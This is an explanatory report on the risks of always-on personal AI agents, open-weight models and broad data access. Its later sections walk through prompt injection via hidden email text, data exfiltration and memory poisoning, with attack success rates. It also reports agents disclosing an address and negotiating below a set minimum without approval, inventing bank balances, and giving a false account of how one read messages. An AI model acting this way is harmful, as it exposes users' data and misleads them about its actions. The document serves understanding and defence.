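# Risks of open-weight, always-on personal AI agents with broad data access

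## What an always-on personal agent is and what open weights change

An always-on personal agent is an AI system that works continuously for one person. Unlike a chatbot, which answers when someone types a question, it also acts on schedules and events. For example, it can monitor an inbox overnight, notice that an airline has moved a flight, look up alternatives and ask in the morning whether to book one. Such work requires access to information people mostly keep to themselves, including their messages and files, sometimes their health records and bank accounts, and a good deal about the people they know.

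Agents of this kind became mass-market products in 2026. Meta launched one named Muse in September, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with its "dots". Enthusiasts had been running a free agent program, now named OpenClaw, on their own computers since late 2025. In October, Meta released an open-weight model from the family behind Muse, which means anyone may download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it, and no company can monitor or withdraw downloaded copies.

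An agent that has this much data about a person carries risks no matter who runs it. Open weights add some risks and remove others, such as the need to trust one company with everything. It is hard to tell which risks depend on open weights without knowing what each part of an agent does, so it helps to follow one through an ordinary day.

### A day in the loop

Suppose a woman leaves an agent running on her home computer, with access to her email, her calendar and a few shopping accounts. At seven in the morning, a timer goes off in the agent software, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, schedules and accounts. The model is a trained network that takes in text or images and generates the next reply or action. It has no clock and retains nothing between sessions, so the software assembles everything the model will need into one long text: the woman's standing instructions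 (summarise the day, spend nothing without asking), notes from earlier sessions, a list of the available tools, and the current time.

The model takes in this text and returns a short request in a fixed format, naming one tool and its settings, such as the calendar and today's entries. The software carries out the request because it holds the password or access key. It then adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole thing to the model again. Next the model requests the unread mail, then perhaps the weather in the city where she has a meeting at noon. This repeats, maybe a dozen times for a five-line summary, until the model produces an answer with no tool request, which the software sends to her phone.

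*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle in OpenClaw. A "gateway" keeps the connections to messaging apps open and routes incoming messages. A "runtime" breaks the task into steps and calls the tools, with the model as its "reasoning engine", and "execution nodes" reach the files, the command line and the web browser. Through this chain, a sentence in plain English can become a command on the user's computer.

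At eleven an event wakes the agent instead of the clock. A shop's newsletter arrives, showing that the television she bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives nearly the same example, in which the dot notices the sale, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agent reaches her email and her shop account through connectors, links that let it read or act in an outside account. It may also use a skill, an add-on of instructions and code that gives it a new ability, here filing refund claims. In OpenClaw a skill is a folder containing a text file that explains what the skill is for and how to use it, often with scripts beside it. Users can install skills that strangers have written.

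In the evening she works late. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot noticed its user working through dinner, checked the calendar and suggested two deliveries with prices. After the user picked one, the dot pulled up the order and waited for approval before placing it. If her own agent makes a similar offer and she replies that she has stopped eating meat, it can write that down. Such notes form the agent's persistent memory, the files it keeps between sessions and reads again in later ones. The note about meat can therefore be part of the text it reads at seven tomorrow.

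Her instructions, the notes and the shop's newsletter all reach the model as one stream of text. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what the agent reads and the model follows it as if the user had written it. In an ordinary setup, using the agent does not change the model's weights. The agent's information about her is stored in the software's memory files and in the accounts behind the connectors, so if she replaced the model tonight, the agent would still have the note about meat tomorrow.

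Many of the limits on unrequested action are also part of the agent software. According to Keverenge, Dots use read-only tools for background research, and the user can set rules that require approval or block certain actions. Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, which helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). People who run their own agent software can loosen or remove such checks, whatever model they use.

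### Open-source software and open-weight models

People often confuse open-source agent software with open-weight models. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can read, change and share its code, but the model it calls is a separate choice. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all closed, among the models that work with it, along with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families with open-weight versions. If someone runs OpenClaw on a laptop and uses Claude as the model, the program is open but the model is closed, and the agent sends each email it processes to the company that serves the model.

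Open weights can also come without an agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a downloadable model that does not include the Muse agent. Someone with suitable hardware can run the model, which picks an agent's next step, but has to find the memory, connectors and approval rules elsewhere. The licence has some commercial terms, though Meta says many developers can use the model for free. Companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq also run Muse Spark Open on their own servers and sell access to it, so an agent can use an open-weight model and still send everything it reads to a data centre.

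Privacy depends mainly on where the model runs, so privacy arguments for open-weight agents are really arguments for running agents locally. Making the weights public lets anyone alter the model, and no one can then recall it.

### Who holds the data and who can stop the model

Most agents fit one of three arrangements. In a hosted agent, the software and the model both run on a company's servers. In a mixed setup, the software runs on the user's machine and calls a company's model over the internet. In a fully local agent, the software and an open-weight model both run on hardware the user controls.

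| | Hosted agent | Mixed setup | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Muse, dots | OpenClaw calling Claude | OpenClaw calling Muse Spark Open at home |
| Who holds the agent's memory and files | The company | The user | The user |
| Who sees the activity | The company | The user; the model's host sees whatever the software sends | The user |
| Who can change the model | The company | The model's host; the user can switch to another | The user |
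| Who can switch the model off | The company; the user can stop using it | The model's host, for its own service; the user can stop calling it | The user |

The table leaves out outside services. In all three columns, a bank sees the payments an agent makes and a mail provider stores the mail. "Fully local" means only that no AI company sees the agent's work, and some data still leaves the house. In the last column, someone who breaks into the home computer gets the user's powers along with her files.

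The agents in the hosted column run on the company's own machines. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software on a larger one. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that this virtual machine holds both the agent and the user's data. Each dot likewise has its own cloud computer and browser. Schenck writes that Meta planned to introduce a "Confidential VM" later in 2026 that would hide the data even from Meta. If that works as described, it would close much of the privacy gap between hosted and local agents, but Meta would keep control, since it would still choose the model and could still end the service.

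In the mixed setup, the memory files sit on the user's disk, but on each round of the loop the software sends the relevant ones to the model's host, along with the mail and documents for the task. The host therefore receives personal data related to whatever the agent has been working on, which is easy to overlook because the agent feels local. OpenClaw can also pick a different model according to cost, performance or availability, as Wang and colleagues note. A user could set it to handle routine jobs with a local model and hard ones with a closed model, in which case the agent would fall under two different columns of the table in the same day.

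Open weights matter even in the mixed setup. An agent that depends on a closed model has to change models if the company retires it, but if one host drops Muse Spark Open, the user can get the same weights from another host. For the same reason, a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

### From OpenClaw to Muse Spark Open

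The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, as Warelay. It went through several more names, including Clawdbot, which drew a trademark complaint from Anthropic. It became OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. In February, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Wang and colleagues counted more than 330,000 stars for OpenClaw on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Stars are bookmarks, so the figure measures interest better than use. A second major version, with easier installation, came out on August 30.

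Muse followed on September 8 for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for them. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures showing that, within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

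OpenAI unveiled dots on September 29, running on its model GPT-6 Astra and able to connect to more than 4,000 apps. At first OpenAI offered them on its more expensive plans, and individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. On December 2 it extended them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide, including in those regions. Within about a year, software that had required some comfort with a command line had become a feature of an ordinary subscription.

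Schenck reports that Muse launched on Muse Spark but gives no version number. The newest version at the time was 1.3, which Meta had released for programmers six days earlier (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated October 12, introduced a stronger model that would "soon power experiences" in Muse, for subscribers first. The model behind Muse may therefore now depend on whether the user pays, and users did not have to do anything for that to happen. In practice, company control of the model mostly brings improvements, and users have little say in when they come.

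Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, three days after Muse Wonder. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, identifies it as the August version of Muse Spark with additional safety training for a model that has to work without a company's outside filters. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang explained that, for security and performance reasons, the company generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

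On the day of its release, the open model was two steps behind Meta's best, Muse Wonder, with version 1.3 in between. It may be closer to 1.3 than one would guess from the version numbers, because the two share a base model, the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, and differ in what Meta did afterwards. Outsiders can now do later-stage training of their own. PyTorch's training tool TorchTitan supported Muse Spark Open from the first day, for both fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results).

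### What it takes to run one at home

Meta presents Muse Spark Open as the first model of its class to run on a desktop, using two linked Apple Mac Studio computers. The model has 816 billion parameters, or weights, which take up about 816 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each. A Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip can have 512 GB of memory, so two hold 1,024 GB, leaving roughly 200 GB for the operating system and the text the model is working on. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the weights would need 1,632 GB and would not fit. A home copy therefore has to be compressed to about 10 bits per weight or fewer. At 4 bits, the weights would take up 408 GB and fit in a single machine, usually with some loss of quality.

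Speed depends on a different number. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for any one token, the unit in which models read and write, about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the computer has to read those 42 billion weights from memory, or 42 GB at 8 bits. The M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes a second:

1,200 GB per second ÷ 42 GB per token ≈ 29 tokens per second

That is the upper limit set by one machine's bandwidth, and real output will be slower. The second machine raises the limit only if both machines read their share of the weights at the same time. If the first runs its layers of the network and then hands over to the second, the limit stays near 29.

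This speed, around 20 words a second, is comfortable for conversation, but agents produce far more text than their users see. If the morning summary takes a dozen rounds and the model writes 300 tokens in each, the writing alone takes about two minutes, and the computer also needs time to process the incoming mail and documents. Slowness matters less for an agent that works through the night than for one that has to answer a message while its user waits.

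The price keeps this out of most homes. Apple sold the 2025 Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, on the older M3 Ultra chip, for about $9,500. Two would cost about $19,000, and the M5 Ultra machines may well cost more. It is also not yet clear how well the model would work as a personal agent. In its own desktop trials, Meta had the model fix bugs and add features in a phone app, and edit footage in a video program. PyTorch describes the model as optimised for coding. Success at these long, multi-step tasks is encouraging, but they don't include personal tasks such as managing a family's calendar or handling a dispute with an insurer.

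Smaller models run on ordinary computers. Kitson notes that in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 15 GB, so it fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. If it uses all its weights for every token, a laptop that reads 120 GB a second from memory could produce at most 8 tokens a second. A model of that size should be able to sort mail, summarise a document or put an appointment in a calendar.

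A weaker model is likely to harm its owner most on tasks with many steps, because errors compound. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step task without an error about 60% of the time, and one that gets 95% right does so about 8% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so these figures overstate the problem, but compounding errors are still a reason someone with a good laptop might want the larger model. Without $19,000 to spend, she would have to rent it from one of the hosts, and the text of her mail would again go to a company.

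## What the agent learns from health, financial and social data

How much anyone could learn from that mail depends on what else the agent reads. An agent can connect an order confirmation with a bank statement, a calendar and a night of sleep data, which is much of what makes it useful. Records often reveal more together than separately (combination), and the model can derive facts from them that nobody told it (inference). The agent may then pass a fact to someone who should not have it (disclosure in the wrong setting). Combination and inference happen even when the agent works as intended, so the user may notice nothing until a fact reaches the wrong person.

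### From a pharmacy receipt to a pregnancy

Suppose the woman with the agent on her home computer has also connected her bank account and a ring that tracks her sleep. In November, her bank record shows only that she paid a pharmacy $23, but the order confirmation in her inbox names the product, folic acid. Her calendar has a morning appointment with a new doctor. The ring shows three weeks of raised skin temperature and resting heart rate.

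Each of these has a dull explanation. To see what happens when they meet, take some invented numbers. Say that 3% of women like her are pregnant at any one time, and that pregnant women are five times as likely as others to make the purchase, six times as likely to have the appointment and eight times as likely to show the ring readings. Singly, the clues raise the probability of pregnancy to 13%, 16% and 20%. Together they multiply the odds:

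3/97 × 5 × 6 × 8 ≈ 7.4

Odds of 7.4 to 1 are a probability of about 88%. Real clues overlap, so the true probability would usually be lower, but the change from "probably not" to "probably" doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Grant and Smarr (2022), in *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection*, analysed smart-ring data from 30 women who had become pregnant. Night-time temperature alone could have flagged the pregnancy an average of about nine days before the women reported a positive test. The sample was small and the analysis was retrospective, but an agent with the same data might detect signs of pregnancy before its user does.

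The model has learned from its training text which things tend to go together, and it can apply that to records it has never seen. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Those models were several generations older than today's and had only public comments to work with. In early testing of Muse, the agent worked out where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026).

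The agent then writes a note in its persistent memory: "probably pregnant, suggest restaurants with good alcohol-free options". The note is meant to help, but it records a guess without the evidence behind it. If the folic acid was for her sister, nothing the agent reads tomorrow will show that the conclusion was shaky. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that stored state lets both errors and sensitive information outlast one conversation and affect later ones, including in other channels.

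A week later her manager writes to ask whether she can cover the Denver office for a few days in March. The agent, which handles her scheduling, replies that March is difficult because of her scan but that she could travel in January. The reply is accurate and polite, but it reveals the scan, which she had not told anyone at work about.

### The right fact for the wrong reader

Her doctor knows about the pregnancy, and perhaps her partner and sister do too, so secrecy isn't a good test of whether the agent violated her privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a better test in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such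 as "in confidence" or "only if she agrees". A flow that follows the norms can violate them if any one of these changes.

The reply to the manager reveals the same fact about the woman that she discussed with her doctor. But the manager has power over her pay, and the reply takes away the choice an employee usually has about when to announce a pregnancy. "March doesn't work, would January suit?" would have been enough.

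The test also explains why a simple filter would not solve the problem. If the agent software blocked every health fact, the agent could not book the scan or claim for it on her insurance. Her consent to the connectors let the agent read the ring's data, presumably for advice about sleep, but it does little to settle whom the agent may tell. Norms are vague and people disagree about them. Some families, for example, would find it odd to hide a pregnancy from a grandmother. An agent acting for one person still has to handle these differences, usually without anyone having written them down.

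### How often agents disclose what they should withhold

Researchers have begun to measure how often models disclose personal information inappropriately, mostly using invented people so that no real secrets are at stake. The study closest to an agent with a long memory is *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues. It gave models synthetic profiles with more than 100 facts per person and tasks in different settings. Each fact was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others, so a model could not do well just by withholding everything. The worst of the leading models disclosed up to 69% of the facts where they were inappropriate. Models that disclosed fewer facts inappropriately often left out information the task required.

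After one task, GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed only 0.1% of the facts, but this rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times each, it reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. The cumulative figure matters more for an always-on agent, since one that handles a dozen errands a day completes 40 tasks within four days. A user who checks one reply and finds no leak also learns little about whether the next reply will contain one.

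*AgentDAM* (2025), by Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, tested web-browsing agents on simulated versions of a forum, a code-sharing site and a shop, with private details mixed into the material for each task. It counted a leak when an agent used a sensitive detail that the task did not need. Agents built on GPT-4, Claude and the open-weight Llama 3 all leaked details, though additional privacy instructions reduced the leaks. In CIMemories, by contrast, privacy instructions tended to make models share everything or nothing. The results probably differ partly because AgentDAM mainly rewards agents for leaving details out, and it is easier to instruct a model to do that than to decide, fact by fact, who should know.

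People want personal agents to negotiate things like prices and dates, but negotiation seems to make agents reveal more private information. In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja and colleagues had several agents, each with private information, work out 200 tasks together. GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, even when explicitly instructed not to.

Direct comparisons with open-weight models are scarcer. An earlier study, *PrivacyLens* (2024), by Shao, Li and colleagues, found that GPT-4 leaked information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%, even with privacy instructions. It also found that models often shared a fact while carrying out a task after correctly answering that it should not be shared. The gap between the two models could easily reflect ability, since GPT-4 was the stronger model. Publishing a model's weights does not itself make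 it leak more. But people who run agents at home mostly have to use smaller models, and if more capable models leak less, these users' agents will leak more.

Open weights also let users train a model to avoid inappropriate disclosure, which a closed model's users can't do themselves. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used only about 700 synthetic examples to train models to work out what is appropriate in a given setting before sharing anything. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while preserving task performance, and the improvement carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark. A developer could train a home model this way and release it publicly.

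The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so it makes no sense to rank the benchmarks by them. The studies all predate Muse, dots and Muse Spark Open. Newer models may well be better, and the products add approval steps that a model alone lacks. The best evidence on the products themselves comes from incidents.

### The Marketplace sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a low offer for a small keyboard, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer his home address.

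*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reconstructs the evening from a screenshot of Muse's own account of it. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account read "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. The buyer had driven half an hour for the keyboard, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*. Muse sent an apology from Robb's account, offered to try another day, and told Robb late that night.

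David Singleton of the Muse team said that in similar reports Meta had investigated, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked about the sale until the buyer had arrived. Both accounts may be right. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Robb later traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, where he had entered his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

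The failure is narrow by Nissenbaum's test. A buyer who is coming to collect something needs the address, so the recipient and the kind of information were normal for the setting. But Robb had assumed that he would agree to the sale first, and that condition was not met. "Always allow" covered the use of an account, and he thought it left that condition in place.

The price error involved another item. Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that the agent had made a mistake but did not comment further. The permission explains why Muse could negotiate, but not why it ignored the minimum. A seller's lowest price is also a kind of private information, and a buyer who gets a hint of it gains at the seller's expense.

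Robb and the buyer made up, and Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he might use it again. He lives in a building with security, and said it could have gone much worse for someone more vulnerable.

### Did Muse read private messages?

A second case from the same month is harder to judge. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, posted screenshots in which Muse asked about a conversation in the Messages app on his Mac. Aten said he had never given Muse access. Muse answered that it had seen "the notification previews, not your message history", but when Aten pressed it on how it got the previews, it gave no good explanation. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) collects early coverage of the exchange.

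Meta denied that this could happen without consent. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the integration "entirely opt-in" and said a user would have to turn on both the Mac security setting Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten maintained he had granted neither.

The developer Manton Reece tested part of Meta's claim by adding code to his own Mac app to read the Messages database (Reece, 2026, *Muse privacy and trust*). His app, like Muse, runs outside Apple's protective "sandbox", but the system still blocked it. When he tried to go through another program that might have the necessary access, the Mac showed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably does not read the database without permission, and that its statements about notifications were made up.

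That is good evidence about the database, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reading the messages. Meta has said that Muse needs the user's permission for accessibility and screen recording to work on a Mac. An agent that can see the screen can presumably read a message banner without accessing the database. It is not known whether this happened to Aten, and a user could easily grant screen recording without thinking of it as permission to read messages. In early October, Apple, without naming Muse, announced new Mac controls because agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

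Some Meta employees feared that Muse, the company's AI agent, was mixing up different people's accounts, according to internal posts reviewed in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes one case in which Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption protects a message between phones, but the receiving phone shows it in plain text in a notification, where any app with notification access can read it. A colleague found that Muse had this access by default on Android. Meta responded that users must opt in and that employees test different versions from those the public uses.

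Ma reports that other alarming, out-of-context messages were invented. While chatting with one employee about tides and fishing weather, Muse stated the balances of two bank accounts, to the cent. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained that built-in prompts, meant to engage users between sessions, were making the model invent things, often about money or safety. That is reassuring about the leak, but an agent that invents a bank balance for its user could also invent one in a message to a landlord.

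An agent's explanation of how it knows something is itself generated text, and it may be false even when the agent did read something. Only a log of what the software opened can show what it read. The company has that log for a hosted agent, but users who run the agent software at home can check the log themselves, whichever model the software calls.

### Friends, family and the limits of revoking access

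The employee's sister had chosen an encrypted service, but her message still reached an agent. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads a person's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". Meta has said that Muse learns about its users and the people they interact with from public information and from what users have "chosen to share". The user decides what to share, but a friend who writes about a divorce has no setting to turn off and probably doesn't know that the user has one.

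Combining data can also expose people who don't use an agent. Suppose one friend's agent has a man's request to borrow money, another's has the news that he cancelled a trip, and a third's has his new address. If all three friends are customers of the same company, it holds the pieces of a profile of him, though he never signed up. Meta says that what Muse learns stays secure for each user, which would keep the pieces apart if true. Fully local agents keep them apart by storing them in different homes, but software is still reading his messages and may repeat them.

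Users can withdraw access by turning off a connector, but this only stops new reading. It doesn't remove messages already copied into session records, or the note about a probable pregnancy, which came from several connectors and isn't tied to any one of them. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the whole transaction history within a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Users of dots can stop their agent from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but information the agent has already received isn't deleted automatically. OpenAI lets people request deletion, and Muse has options to delete message history and other data.

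Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models by default. Finding and removing what a model has learned from personal data is harder than deleting a file. If a company trains a model on personal conversations and then publishes its weights, every copy will contain anything the model has memorised. Muse Spark Open is based on a model from August, before Muse's public launch, so this risk mainly concerns later releases.

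### Who can read the data, and whether local is more private

A hosted agent can expose personal data to more people than users expect. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal posts showing that contractors had quietly placed some of the phone calls users made through Muse. Someone who asks an agent to phone a clinic may not expect a contractor to learn the reason for the call.

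Meta's planned private mode, the Confidential VM, would still run the agent on a server but shield its data from the server's operator. In such systems, the processor generally encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator can't read. Before sending any data, the user's device requests a signed statement from the processor of which software is running, and connects only if it is the expected version. The user still has to trust the chip maker and that software, but no longer every employee with access to the server. For a personal agent, the protection also has to cover the machines that run the model. It can't protect the information in a task once the agent hands that task to a human caller.

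The seal is also weakest against the company that owns the data centre, which is the party it is meant to keep out. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extracted secrets from sealed machines on current Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than $1,000 to build. The attack requires physical access to the server, because the device sits on the connection between the processor and its memory. Unlike most outside hackers, the company has that access, but it would have to attack its own customers deliberately, which is a much bigger step than an employee looking something up.

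| | Can the AI company read the data? | Where could a thief find it? | Who has to protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Yes | The company's servers, or the user's account | Mostly the company |
| Hosted agent in a sealed machine | Not in normal operation, if the seal covers everything | Mostly the user's account or phone | The company and the chip maker |
| Mixed setup | Whatever the software sends to the model | The user's computer, or the model's host | The user and the host |
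| Fully local agent | No | The user's computer | The user |

Advocates of fully local agents are therefore right that no AI company receives the data, so none can train on it or later change how it uses it. This is a large gain, and users don't have to trust a privacy policy to get it. They can also delete the memory files and check that they are gone, including from backups.

The woman's computer still holds an unusually rich store of data in one place. Before she had an agent, a burglar or a piece of malicious software would have had to get into her bank, mail and health app separately and then make sense of what was there. Now the computer holds the credentials for all three, along with a readable summary. Jin and colleagues list persistent transcripts, stored files and broad access to accounts among OpenClaw's main privacy risks, and these three remain when the model is local. Disk encryption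 helps less than usual because it protects a computer that is switched off, and an always-on agent needs one that is running and unlocked. Outsiders can also use prompt injection to try to make the agent send the data out.

Unlike most households, a large company employs people to watch for break-ins. But a break-in at the company can expose millions of people at once, while someone attacking home machines has to find them one by one, which gives some protection to anyone who isn't a particular target. Whether an agent is safer at home or hosted by a company depends on whom the user has reason to fear. A journalist worried about what a company might hand over has a strong case for keeping everything at home, but someone whose controlling partner knows the password to the family computer may be safer with a hosted agent.

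## How outsiders can take control of a personal agent

A stranger who wants the woman's bank statements could try to get them through her agent, which is easier than breaking into her home computer or stealing her passwords. Anyone who knows her email address can send text that the model will read, and the model's output determines what the software does with her accounts. The right text may cause the agent to use her access to send the stranger the statements.

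### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Most software keeps commands and data apart. When a customer types a name into a shop's order form, a well-built website sends the database a fixed command and sends the name separately. If someone types a command instead of a name, the database stores it as text. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so the user's request and a stranger's email reach it in one sequence of text.

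The agent software labels the parts of the model's input, marking where the user's words begin and where a tool's result begins. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight than text from outside, but this training makes a model likely, not certain, to respect the labels. The survey of OpenClaw by Wang and colleagues lists attacks that imitate the markers, so that a stranger's text appears to come from someone the model should trust.

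An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would be useless for handling email, because many emails contain instructions the user wants it to act on, such as "please reply by Friday" or "use this link to reschedule". The agent has to judge which instructions the user would approve of, and attackers can write instructions that seem acceptable.

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted requests succeed more often when they are close to the agent's task. Most tests plant an unrelated request, such as changing the user's password while the agent sets up a payment. This paper also tested requests close to the task, such as scheduling a payment of 51 instead of 50. With three tries at each task, these succeeded more often than the unrelated requests on all seven models. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection,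 the success rate rose from 3.2% for unrelated requests to 36.7% for requests meant to make its answer wrong. An extra unit on a payment matters less than a stolen password, but a model that passes the usual tests may still be easy to steer.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three properties that together allow prompt injection to lead to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to find private data and send it to the stranger.

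A personal agent has access to both private data and untrusted content as soon as it connects to an inbox, which holds letters from the bank as well as messages from strangers. Email is only one of the ways an agent can send data out. An agent that can open web pages can leak data by including it in the address it requests, which the website's owner can see. Calendar invitations and online forms can also carry data out.

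Removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to content from outsiders, or its ability to communicate would prevent most thefts, but also much of what people want from the agent. Without private data, it can't find the user's flight. If it reads nothing from outsiders, it won't notice that a television the user bought is now cheaper, and if it can't communicate, it can't ask for a refund. Running the model on the user's own computer doesn't remove any of the three. Developers can try to separate them within one agent, for example by denying the part that reads strangers' mail access to the user's files.

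Willison's test is about data theft. An outsider who wants the agent to delete files or place an order needs only text that the model will read and a tool that can carry out the action.

### From a hostile email to stolen data

Suppose that at two in the morning the woman receives what looks like a notice that a parcel is late. Below the visible text, the sender has added a passage for the model in white letters on a white background. In it, the sender poses as her agent software and asks for her latest bank statement as part of a routine check.

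At seven, the timer starts the morning summary. The model requests the unread mail, and the software adds the full text of each message to the sequence, including the white letters. A good model would usually ignore them, but this time it returns a request to search her mail for bank statements. The software cannot detect that the request originated with a stranger. Because the request is valid and names a tool she has approved, the software runs the search and adds the statement to the sequence.

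Next the model requests a web page, supposedly to check on the parcel, at an address that includes her account number and balance. The software fetches the page. The page may well be blank, but the stranger's server has recorded the address and the data in it. Her rule about asking before spending money didn't apply, because no money was spent. A minute later her phone shows a summary of five emails, one of them about a late parcel.

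Text planted in material an agent reads can make it act against its user and hide this in its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers generally had to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in the final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and text planted in a marketing message makes the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

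### Planted instructions that act later

If an agent has persistent memory, an email can cause harm long after it arrives. The planted text could be an instruction to note that the woman's accountant has a new address. Three weeks later, she tells the agent to send her tax papers to her accountant, and it sends them to the stranger. The request is her own, and nothing in that day's mail is hostile. Deleting the original email would not remove the note from the agent's memory.

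Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, studied this kind of attack, often called memory poisoning, on a working copy of OpenClaw. The agent ran on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files, though Stripe was in test mode and the researchers controlled every recipient address. They sort the files an agent keeps between sessions into "knowledge" (what it has learned, such as the owner's habits), "identity" (its character and rules, and a profile of its owner) and "capability" (its skills).

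The study has 12 scenarios. In six, the agent leaks private data, such as a passport scan, psychiatric notes or customers' payment records. In the other six, it does something hard to undo, such as refunding recent charges, ending a contract by email or deleting its own workspace. The researchers first planted false content in one group of files and then, usually in a new session, sent a request that would trigger the harm. In one case, they got the agent to record a made-up habit of issuing refunds, and a later request for "the usual refund pass" led it to refund a batch of customers without asking. An agent with clean files asked for confirmation first.

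An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without checking with its owner. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs and rounded to the nearest percent.

| Model | Clean files | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 81% | 63% | 58% |
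| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 44% | 33% | 55% |

All four models are closed, so open weights can't explain these results. The skills column combines two different attacks. Opus 4.6 carried out harmful instructions in a skill's text 3.3% of the time, but it ran harmful code in a script that came with the skill 100% of the time, because it didn't read the script first.

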